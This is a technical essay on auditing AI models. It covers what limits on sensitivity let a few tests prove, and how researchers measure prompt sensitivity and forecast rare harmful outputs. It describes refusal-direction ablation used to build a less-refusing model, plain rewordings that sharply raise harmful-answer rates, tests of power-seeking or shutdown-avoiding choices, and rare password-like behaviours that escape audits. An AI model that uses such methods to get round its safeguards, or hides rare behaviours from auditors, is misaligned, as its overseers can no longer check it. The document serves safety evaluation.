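Gopalan and colleagues proved that if a yes-or-no function *f* of *n* bits has maximum sensitivity at most *s*, its values on a Hamming ball of radius 2*s* determine all its other values. The ball consists of every string within 2*s* bit flips of a chosen center.

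The proof uses a majority vote. At most *s* neighbors of a string *x* have a different output from *x*. Among any 2*s* + 1 neighbors, at least *s* + 1 therefore agree with *x*, so

$$f(x) = \mathrm{Majority}\big(f(y_1), \dots, f(y_{2s+1})\big)$$

for any 2*s* + 1 neighbors *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>2*s*+1</sub>.

If the center is the string of all 0s, the ball contains every string with at most 2*s* ones. A string with 2*s* + 1 ones has 2*s* + 1 neighbors in the ball, one for each 1 that could become a 0, and the function's value on the string is the majority of its values on those neighbors. Once the values for all strings with 2*s* + 1 ones are known, the same rule gives the values for strings with 2*s* + 2 ones, and so on up to *n*. Any other center works too.

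For *n* = 100 and *s* = 2, the ball has radius 4 and contains

$$1 + 100 + 4{,}950 + 161{,}700 + 3{,}921{,}225 = 4{,}087{,}976$$

strings. Running the function on these reveals its output on all 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. The radius cannot be any smaller in general. Karthik C. S. and Tavenas (2016), in *On the Sensitivity Conjecture for Disjunctive Normal Forms*, constructed, for every *s* above 1, two different functions of maximum sensitivity *s* that agree on a ball of radius 2*s* − 1.

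If the limit on sensitivity is wrong, the vote can give a false answer without warning. Gopalan and colleagues use the example of OR, which returns 0 only on the string of all 0s and is in effect a password function with its outputs swapped. In a small ball around the string of all 1s, every output is 1. The vote then predicts 1 everywhere, which is wrong for the string of all 0s.

A limit on maximum sensitivity also makes a single test informative. If an auditor flips *t* randomly chosen bits of any string one after another, each flip has at most an *s*/(*n* − *t* + 1) chance of hitting one of the *s* sensitive positions. Adding up these chances shows that the output changes with probability at most *st*/(*n* − *t* + 1), which is 10.4% for *n* = 100, *s* = 2 and *t* = 5. The output on one tested string is therefore also the output on at least 67 million of the 75 million strings exactly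 five flips away, although the auditor can't tell from that test which ones.

Often an auditor only wants to know whether some behavior ever occurs. Let *f* = 1 on the strings where it does. Gopalan and colleagues show that if any such strings exist, they make up at least 2<sup>−*s*</sup> of all strings. The proof is by induction on *n*, and it needs the limit *s* only at strings where *f* = 1. With no bits there is a single string, and the claim is trivial. Otherwise, we split the strings into two halves by their first bit.

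- If the behavior occurs in both halves, each half is a function of *n* − 1 bits to which the claim already applies. The behavior therefore fills at least a 2<sup>−*s*</sup> share of each half, and so of the whole.
- If it occurs in only one half, flipping the first bit stops the behavior wherever it occurs. That accounts for one of the *s* sensitive positions and leaves at most *s* − 1 within the half. The behavior fills at least a 2<sup>−(*s*−1)</sup> share of that half, which is a 2<sup>−*s*</sup> share of the whole.

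If the behavior occurs at all, a uniformly random string then shows it with probability at least 2<sup>−*s*</sup>. About 3 × 2<sup>*s*</sup> random tests will find it with 95% probability, however long the strings are. The table compares this number with the number of tests needed to learn the whole function by majority vote.

| Maximum sensitivity *s* | Random tests to find any behavior that occurs | Tests to determine the whole function, *n* = 100 |
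|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5,051 |
| 2 | 11 | 4,087,976 |
| 5 | 95 | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| 10 | about 3,000 | 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 20 | about 3 million | 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

Smoothness lets a clean result support a worst-case claim. Without it, 10,000 clean runs are consistent with as many as 300,000 failures in a billion uses. If the maximum sensitivity is at most 10, a model that fails on even one input would pass 10,000 uniformly random tests less than once in 17,000 audits.

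The same fact lets an auditor check a description of the model's behavior with few random tests. If two functions each have maximum sensitivity *s*, the function that marks where they disagree has maximum sensitivity at most 2*s*. So if they differ anywhere, they differ on at least a 2<sup>−2*s*</sup> share of strings, which for *s* = 2 is one in sixteen. If both the model and a proposed rule for its behavior are this smooth, 47 random tests are enough to expose a wrong rule with 95% probability, though finding the right rule may take far more.

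An auditor needs many more prompts when the inputs are text. Suppose each position holds one of *q* tokens, and let sensitivity be the number of positions where replacing the token can change the output. Both proofs still hold, but the ball is much larger and the minimum share falls to *q*<sup>−*s*</sup>. With 100 positions, a vocabulary of 100,000 and *s* = 2, the ball contains about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> prompts. A behavior could be limited to one prompt in ten billion. Finding it would take about 30 billion random prompts, and nearly all of them would be gibberish.

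### The sensitivity conjecture

Sensitivity counts only single flips, and for nearly thirty years it was an open problem whether a function could have low sensitivity at every input and still be complicated in other ways. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, settled the matter by proving that

$$s(f) \ge \sqrt{\deg(f)}.$$

A function of maximum sensitivity 2 is therefore a sum of parities of at most four bits each. Combined with earlier results, the theorem also implies that, at any input, at most *s*<sup>4</sup> non-overlapping groups of bits can each change the output when all the bits in the group flip together. The best earlier limit was exponential in *s*.

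Huang's proof concerns the *n*-dimensional cube, whose corners are the strings. Any set of more than half the corners includes one with at least √*n* neighbors in the set. (Exactly half is not enough, because no two strings with an even number of 1s are neighbors.) To show this, Huang built a table of numbers with a row and a column for each corner:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_n = \begin{pmatrix} A_{n-1} & I \\ I & -A_{n-1} \end{pmatrix}.$$

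The matrix has entries of 1 or −1 for neighboring corners and 0 for all others. Multiplying it by itself gives *n* times the identity matrix *I*, and half of its eigenvalues are √*n* and half are −√*n*. If one keeps only the rows and columns for a set of more than half the corners, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √*n*, by a standard theorem. That eigenvalue cannot exceed the largest number of neighbors any corner in the set has within the set.

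Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial had shown in 1992 that such a result would prove the conjecture. Take a function of *n* bits with degree *n* and outputs +1 and −1, and multiply it by the parity of all its bits. The average of this product is the function's coefficient for the full set of bits, which is not zero, so the product takes one of its two values at more than half the corners. Some corner in that majority would then have at least √*n* neighbors with the same product. Moving to any of these neighbors flips one bit and reverses the parity, so the function's output must reverse too. The function therefore has sensitivity at least √*n* at that corner. If the degree is smaller than *n*, the same argument applies to the remaining bits after fixing those outside a largest parity in the function's expansion.

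### A limit on average sensitivity

A function's average sensitivity, as(*f*), is the weighted average number of bits in its parities, so parities of more than *d* bits hold at most as(*f*)/*d* of the total weight. If the average sensitivity is 1, for example, parities of ten bits or fewer hold at least 90% of the weight.

In 1989 Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan introduced a way of learning functions of this kind, the low-degree algorithm. It runs the function on *N* random strings *X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>*N*</sub>, estimates the coefficient of every set *S* of at most *d* bits, and predicts new outputs from the sign of the resulting sum:

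$$\alpha_S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X_j)\prod_{i \in S} X_{j,i}, \qquad h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\sum_{|S| \le d} \alpha_S \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) states that if larger parities hold less than a share *ε*, the prediction is wrong on a share of strings at most proportional to *ε*, and the running time is *n*<sup>*O*(*d*)</sup>, meaning *n* to a power proportional to *d*.

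That can still be a very long time. Zhang (2024), in *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory*, works out the number of samples for functions with no parities above *d* bits. If there are *M* coefficients to estimate and *δ* is the acceptable chance of a bad sample, then

$$N = \frac{2M}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}$$

samples are enough. For 100 bits, *d* = 2, 10% errors and 95% confidence, this is about 1.2 million. For *d* = 10, the value suggested by an average sensitivity of 1, it is about 10<sup>16</sup>.

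Alexandros Eskenazis and Paata Ivanisvili later found that, for a fixed degree and error, the number of samples need only grow as the logarithm of *n*. Their method keeps only the large coefficients. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so at most 1/*a*<sup>2</sup> of them can be larger than *a*, however long the strings are. But the constants in Zhang's formula are large. For 100 bits and *d* = 2 it requires about 360 million samples, and it requires fewer than the older formula only for strings longer than about 1,600 bits.

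Neither method would find a password. With outputs +1 and −1, a password function on 100 bits has a constant term of 1 − 2<sup>−99</sup>, and every other coefficient is 2<sup>−99</sup> or −2<sup>−99</sup>, too small to distinguish from zero with any feasible sample. The low-degree algorithm would predict the same output for every string and would be wrong on only one, which is well within its error limit. Servedio explains that learning theory allows a small error because ruling out every rare case could require seeing every input.

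Friedgut (1998) proved in *Boolean Functions With Low Average Sensitivity Depend On Few Coordinates* that a function with average sensitivity *K* agrees, on all but a share *ε* of strings, with a function that depends on at most *e*<sup>*cK*/*ε*</sup> bits, where *c* is a constant. Functions of few bits are called juntas. If *K* is small, an auditor can hope to identify the positions that matter and ignore the rest.

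Learning a junta is much easier when the learner can choose the inputs. According to Servedio, the fastest known method for learning a junta of *k* out of *n* bits from random examples takes about *n*<sup>0.6*k*</sup> steps, or 10<sup>12</sup> for ten bits out of 100. A learner that can choose inputs needs only about 2<sup>*k*</sup> steps times some power of *n*, because it can flip bits one at a time and see which ones affect the output.

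Friedgut's theorem leaves the same gap as low-degree learning, however. If a model returns the first bit of its input except on one secret string, the junta that approximates it is FIRST, and the secret string is among the errors. A 1% error rate on 100-bit strings allows about 10<sup>28</sup> exceptions. Letting the auditor choose the inputs does not help either, because each run rules out only one candidate for the secret string.

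The theorem also weakens quickly as *K* grows. *Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?* (2019) points out that it becomes trivial when *K* is a large enough multiple of log *n*, because the junta may then include every bit. MAJORITY on about 100 bits has an average sensitivity of only 8, yet every position has equal influence and no small group of positions comes close to determining the result. *Isoperimetric Inequalities Made Simpler* (Eldan, Kindler and colleagues, 2022) shows that it is enough to limit the average of *s*(*f*, *x*)<sup>*p*</sup> for some fixed *p* between ½ and 1, a weaker condition than Friedgut's that gives less weight to a few very sensitive strings. It still concludes only that the function is close to a junta, so exceptions remain possible.

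### Lipschitz functions and dimension

For functions of real numbers, a Lipschitz constant *L* plays the part of maximum sensitivity. Suppose that a function takes *d* numbers between 0 and 1, and measure the distance between two inputs by the largest difference in any one of these numbers. A test fixes the output to within *η* at every point no farther than *η*/*L* away. Each test therefore covers a small cube with sides of length 2*η*/*L*, and covering the whole space takes about

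$$\left(\frac{L}{2\eta}\right)^{d}$$

tests. This is the covering number. With *L* = 1 and *η* = 0.1 it is 5<sup>*d*</sup>: 5 tests for one number, about 10 million for ten numbers and 8 × 10<sup>69</sup> for a hundred.

If a point is farther than *η*/*L* from every test, an auditor cannot guarantee a prediction within *η* there, however the tests were chosen. The function that returns *L* times the distance to the nearest test obeys the Lipschitz limit and is zero at every test, but it exceeds *η* at that point. Its negative obeys the same limit and is also zero at every test, so the tests cannot distinguish the two functions, and no prediction at that point can be within *η* of both.

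Bridge engineers avoid this problem because they assume more than a Lipschitz limit. If a bridge bends in proportion to its load and the effects of several trucks add up, they need only ten tests for ten truck positions, one for each. With only a Lipschitz limit, they could need millions. Proportionality is an unrealistic assumption for a neural network. With BERT's 768 entries per token, the covering number in the example above would be about 10<sup>537</sup> for a single token. The inputs that occur in practice may fill a region of far fewer dimensions, which an auditor could cover with fewer tests, but the conclusion would not extend beyond that region.

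### What the tests cannot confirm

The 3/*m* bound also applies when an auditor estimates average sensitivity from random flips. If none of 10,000 flips changes the output of a function on 100 bits, the average sensitivity is at most 100 × 3/10,000 = 0.03 with 95% confidence.

No such estimate works for the maximum sensitivity. Take any function on 100 bits with maximum sensitivity 2 and reverse its output on one secret string. The average sensitivity changes by at most 200/2<sup>100</sup>, but the maximum jumps to at least 98. If an auditor ran a million random strings and all 100 neighbors of each, the chance of including the secret string would be about one in 10<sup>22</sup>. Otherwise, the two functions would produce identical results, so no analysis of the results could tell them apart. Assuming a low maximum sensitivity, like assuming that three programs fail independently, would make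 the tests far more informative, but the tests cannot establish that the assumption is true.

Tests can refute the claim that no input has more than *s* sensitive positions, because a single counterexample is enough. A sufficiently rare failure also refutes it. If a behavior occurs on one uniformly random string in a million, the 2<sup>−*s*</sup> result implies that some string has a sensitivity of at least 20. An auditor who finds such a failure therefore also learns that the model is not smooth enough for a few thousand passing tests to rule out other failures. Tests cannot establish that the limit holds at every input, which requires something else, such as a mathematical proof about the network's weights.

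The other gap is that the 3/*m* bound, low-degree learning and Friedgut's theorem all allow a small share of errors, measured on the distribution the tests were drawn from. Servedio compares this to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and in 1993 they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another.

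An auditor can use the failure rate in testing to limit the failure rate in use if the two input distributions are not too different. If no input is more than *R* times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most *R* times the rate in testing. With *R* = 100, 10,000 tests without a failure support a limit of 3% on the failure rate in use, compared with 0.03% in testing. If a user enters the same secret 100-bit string every time and the test inputs are drawn uniformly, *R* is 2<sup>100</sup>, and the limit is so far above 100% that it rules nothing out.

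A true limit on maximum sensitivity applies to every input, regardless of how inputs are distributed in use. But the rule of 3 × 2<sup>*s*</sup> tests requires test strings chosen uniformly at random. An auditor who tests only realistic prompts may never try the inputs that produce the behavior, even if they make up a 2<sup>−*s*</sup> share of all strings.

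## From tested prompts to untested ones in language models

No one has proved a limit on how sensitive a large language model can be to changes in prompts of realistic length, so auditors have to test how far the result for one prompt carries over to others. They usually change something about a prompt that should not matter, such as its layout or wording, and check whether the answer changes.

### Formatting and scoring

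Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or more solved examples and a new question, with labels such as "Passage:" and "Answer:" before the parts. They varied the capitalization of the labels, the punctuation and spacing around them, and the numbering of the answer options. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten formats at random and measured the spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats.

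The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, which Meta released in 2023, differed by 76 points between two formats. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions also had large spreads. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. When one of the two larger LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least two points in one format, it lost by at least two points in another format 14% of the time.

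These accuracies came from comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the valid answers, not from reading what it wrote. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such scoring rules cause much of the apparent sensitivity. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve versions of each prompt. Where possible, they scored the answers both by a fixed rule and with another language model, which compared the written answer with the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the rule, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points when the language model judged the answers. On a set of mathematics problems, where the rule already recognized equivalent expressions, both kinds of scoring gave similarly stable results.

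The models and prompts were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the scoring. Hua and colleagues tested only newer models, so their findings don't show that the LLaMA-2 results were also an artifact.

Their own data also contain much sensitivity that does not appear in the averages. For each benchmark, people checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve versions of the prompt. On 27% of the questions, at least one version changed whether the answer was correct. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, 48% of the answers depended on the version. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the figure was 14%. Its overall accuracy hardly moved because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right mostly cancelled out. An auditor could therefore predict Gemma-2's accuracy with a new format quite well, but would often be wrong about a particular question.

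### Rewording prompts for current models

A model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs, so the effect of rewording a prompt has to be compared with the effect of rerunning it. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) makes this comparison for GPT-5.6, which had to judge whether 200 items were safe under a written policy. Rerunning the same prompt changed 6.3% of the verdicts, and rewriting it without changing its meaning changed no more than that. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 59%, always from unsafe to safe. This is close to what an auditor would want, since the verdicts changed little with wording and a lot with meaning. Smaller judges were worse at distinguishing changes in wording from changes in meaning.

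*Mind the GAP* (2026) found a similar contrast in six models that could act by calling software tools. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, either encouraged tool use or stressed safety. Switching from the first version to the second raised the rate of safe behavior from 16% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 95% for the Claude model tested. The user's request was either explicit or stated only the goal, and this made a significant difference only for GPT-5.2, of ten points.

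On other tasks, models' answers still depend strongly on wording. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) asked models, in two different wordings, which way the symbols on an eye chart pointed. Claude gave the same answer under both wordings for every chart. Grok did so for only 42% of the charts in its fast mode, but for all of them when it reasoned at length first. Gemini's consistency fell from 75% in fast mode to 50% with longer reasoning, so longer reasoning does not reliably make a model less sensitive to wording.

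Refusals can be just as erratic. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure option and a gamble. On a task about the model's own autonomy, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Two earlier models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, never refused. The refusals came from a safety filter whose output includes no reasons, so the cause is unknown.

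Filters complicate audits because the auditor is testing several functions at once. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For Opus 5, a classifier blocked 17.4% of these prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore produced about three quarters of the refusals that a benchmark would attribute to the model.

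The judge's verdicts also depend on how its instructions are written. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested twelve versions of the instructions given to Claude Sonnet as a judge. Depending on the version, Claude Sonnet judged between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful. Most of that range remained when only the surface wording of the instructions varied. Before concluding that a model reacts to a rewording, an auditor therefore has to rule out the judge, the filter and chance as causes of the difference.

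### One answer and ten thousand

Chance matters most for prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) varied the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Outcomes changed 7.8% of the time at temperature 0 and 19.4% of the time at temperature 1. Judging each prompt by a single answer misclassified 7.6% of them.

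Sampling a few more answers per prompt helps only a little. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* began its search with 7,664 prompts and found between 9 and 144 per model that drew both refusals and compliance in four samples. But a prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% produces the behavior at least once in four samples only about 4% of the time, so nearly all such prompts would have looked like firm refusals.

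The experiment by Angell and colleagues, with 10,000 answers per request, can detect much rarer harmful answers. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.0% under greedy decoding to 27.1%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both started at 1.6%, but Qwen reached 63.9% and Llama 74%. A test with one answer per request would have missed this difference. A request has an even chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples when its elicitation probability is about one in 14,000. Most of the requests that Llama appeared to refuse reliably were probably near or above that level.

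### Importance sampling

Measuring 25 rewordings of 309 requests with 10,000 answers each would take about 77 million answers per model. To avoid generating that many, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which draws answers from a different model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the difference between the two models.

Let *p*(*x* | *c*) be the probability that the original model gives answer *x* to prompt *c*, and *u*(*x* | *c*) the probability that the unsafe model gives it. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

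$$q(c) = \mathrm{E}_{x \sim p}[h(x)] = \mathrm{E}_{x \sim u}\left[\frac{p(x \mid c)}{u(x \mid c)}\,h(x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{u(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i),$$

where *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*k*</sub> are answers from the unsafe model. The fraction makes each harmful answer count for less if the unsafe model gives it too often.

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times, and the unsafe model does so half the time because it is 5,000 times as likely to give each harmful answer. Of 500 answers from the unsafe model, about 250 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/5,000, so they add up to 0.05, and dividing that by 500 answers gives the original model's rate of one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the auditor would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

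To build the unsafe model, Angell and colleagues averaged the original model's internal activations separately over harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of that direction from the activations at every layer makes the model refuse less. Removing too much would make the unsafe model write answers that the original would almost never give, and the fractions would become erratic. They therefore mixed the two models' token probabilities, or let the original model take over after the first few tokens, and chose the settings that gave the steadiest estimates.

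In practice the fractions vary from answer to answer, so the savings are smaller than in the example. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than brute-force sampling to produce matching estimates. It requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors of closed models usually lack. If the original model can be harmful in a way that the unsafe model hardly ever is, most runs will miss it and give an estimate that is too low, with no sign of the error.

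### How far a harmless rewrite moves the probability

This more efficient method let Angell and colleagues measure how rewording a request changes the probability of eliciting a harmful answer. They had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 plain rewrites of each request, without trying to get around refusals. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated one in eight million chance, approximately, of answering harmfully. A rewrite that asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances" raised the chance to 28%.

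Ten thousand samples cannot confirm a probability of one in eight million, so the smaller figure is uncertain. The effect itself does not depend on it. For 100 requests, the researchers drew 100 answers to the original and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimate, this time by ordinary sampling:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Requests with a harmful answer, worst rewrite |
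|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

These were the worst of 25 rewrites, and a typical one would have a smaller effect. Some also softened the request. One user wanted to dispute a credit card charge to trick a store into a refund, and the rewrite kept the dispute but dropped the word "trick". Part of the effect may therefore be a reasonable response to a slightly different meaning. That seems unlikely for the xenophobia example, where the two questions mean the same thing.

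A low elicitation probability for one wording is thus weak evidence about the next. The distribution of probabilities over many wordings is another matter. If a share *F*(*τ*) of prompts have an elicitation probability of at most *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds *τ* is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

For instance, if 1% of the tested prompts are above 10%, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will be above 10% is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated *F* from a random 30% of their 7,725 rewrites and predicted the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were close to the actual results at several values of *τ*.

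The forecast works even though single rewrites are erratic, because both groups were sampled at random from the same collection. Both groups contained rewrites of the same 309 requests, so the test covered new wordings but not new requests. Angell and colleagues present the forecast as an application of extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, but they used only the observed distribution, so it assigns no probability to anything worse than the worst prompt tested.

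### Extrapolating to the worst prompt in a deployment

A model in use receives far more prompts than an auditor can test, and the worst of them will probably be worse than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how much worse. They consider each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior, and define *Q*(*n*) as the value that one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. *Q*(1,000) is then roughly the highest elicitation probability to expect among 1,000 prompts.

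They first convert each elicitation probability *q* to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln q),$$

which spreads out the values near zero. Extreme value theory says that, for a wide range of distributions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. Under this assumption, the logarithm of the share of prompts with scores above *ψ* falls along a straight line, *aψ* + *b*, once *ψ* is high enough. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Setting the share to 1/*n* and solving for the score gives −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and converting back to probabilities gives

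$$-\ln Q(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

The slope *a* is negative, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies the logarithm of *Q* by the same factor below 1.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of one in a million, and one in 1,000 reaches one in 10,000. In base 10 the negative logarithms are 6 and 4, so the factor is ⅔. The remaining rows follow from it:

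| Number of prompts *n* | −log<sub>10</sub> *Q*(*n*) | *Q*(*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Each prompt in this test would be unlikely to produce the behavior if the auditor ran it once, but the forecast is that one of 100,000 prompts would produce it about once in 60 tries. This forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the second measurement had been one in 100,000, the factor would be ⅚, and the forecast probability for 100,000 prompts would be about fifty times lower.

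Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. They computed, without sampling, the probability that a model would write one particular harmful sentence, and used it as a stand-in for harmful answers in general. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

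The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

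Two other tests came closer to real behavior. In one, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term from the instructions. The forecasts were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, and 75% of them were right about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. In the other test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under system prompts that gave it different jobs and personalities. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 when no tested system prompt had made that choice the more likely one.

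The worst prompt is not the only concern, because small probabilities accumulate. If users send *n* prompts and receive one answer to each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - q(c_i)\big).$$

If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a dangerous behavior, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

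All these forecasts assume that the tested prompts and later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest using records of past use or a small trial release to meet this condition, but they point out that malicious users may adapt to the model. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand tests to a billion uses requires extrapolating by six.

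The extrapolation also assumes that the ten highest scores belong to the same smooth tail as the scores of far rarer prompts, a weakness that a larger sample from the same distribution may not remove. If a model behaves like a password function and complies fully on one prompt in a billion, the ten highest scores among 1,000 prompts will almost certainly show no sign of it, and the line will look just as straight.

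### Estimating rare outputs over random inputs

Sampled answers are one source of rare events, and the choice of prompt is another. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, removed the first source to study the second. Their models always output the most probable next token, and the task was to estimate how often a random input *x* from a distribution *D* makes a model *M* output a chosen token *t*:

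$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) = t].$$

They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and eight input distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or random English words. To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2<sup>32</sup>) inputs from each distribution. They picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times per token, which is too few for random sampling to be useful.

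Two of the four methods used importance sampling over inputs instead of answers. One made each input token more likely if it tended to raise the model's score for *t*. The other took a random walk toward high-scoring inputs, changing one token at a time, so it could also exploit combinations of tokens. The random walk did better on the larger models, where such combinations probably matter more.

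The other two methods did not need to find any input that produced *t*. The more successful one recorded the vector from which the model computes its final scores, split each vector into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these that would produce *t*. It is accurate if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts may not be. The last method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the score of *t* and the highest score, and was barely better than always guessing the same number.

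Importance sampling gave the best estimates in these experiments, but Wu and Hilton describe a case where it would fail completely. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular hash. The probability of that hash is still easy to estimate, because treating the output as random gives 2<sup>−256</sup>.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the scoring measure. Wu and Hilton used one that becomes infinite when a method estimates zero, as importance sampling does whenever it finds no suitable input. To avoid this, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not know. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) instead used a measure that stays finite, and found that importance sampling often returned zero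 for the rarest tokens.

They also introduced a method based on splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a random sample and keeps the fraction that comes closest to the event. From these it generates new samples that are at least as close, and it repeats the process until some of them reach the event. If each of *m* rounds keeps a share *p*<sub>0</sub>, and a share *s* of the final sample reaches the event, the estimated probability is

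$$p_0^{\,m}\, s.$$

With *p*<sub>0</sub> = 10%, three rounds and *s* = 40%, the estimate is 0.0004. Samples of 100 would be enough for such an estimate, which would take about 400 runs in total. The event would probably not occur in 400 ordinary random inputs.

Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the models' internal vectors. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting was the best method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized more, recombination did better because it tends to estimate too high, an error that a safety auditor might well prefer. All this evidence comes from tiny models and single tokens, and some of the internal vectors that splitting uses may not correspond to any possible text.

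Splitting can also work from inputs and outputs alone. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers, which waste computing power. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models, with as few as 200 runs per estimate. They made their prompts by converting random vectors to the nearest tokens in another model's vocabulary. Using a different model for this conversion changed the estimated probabilities substantially. They therefore offer the figures for comparing models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in use.

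The method relies on a form of smoothness in which prompts with fairly long answers lead toward prompts with longer ones. A password function has no such intermediate steps, so splitting would do no better than random sampling.

### Rates across a population of prompts

It can be hard to predict a model's answer to one untested prompt but not how often it behaves a certain way over many prompts, provided the auditor samples from the right population. The best current evidence comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next answer. They used the share of these answers that showed some kind of misbehavior as their forecast for the new model. After the release,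 they measured the same share in actual use.

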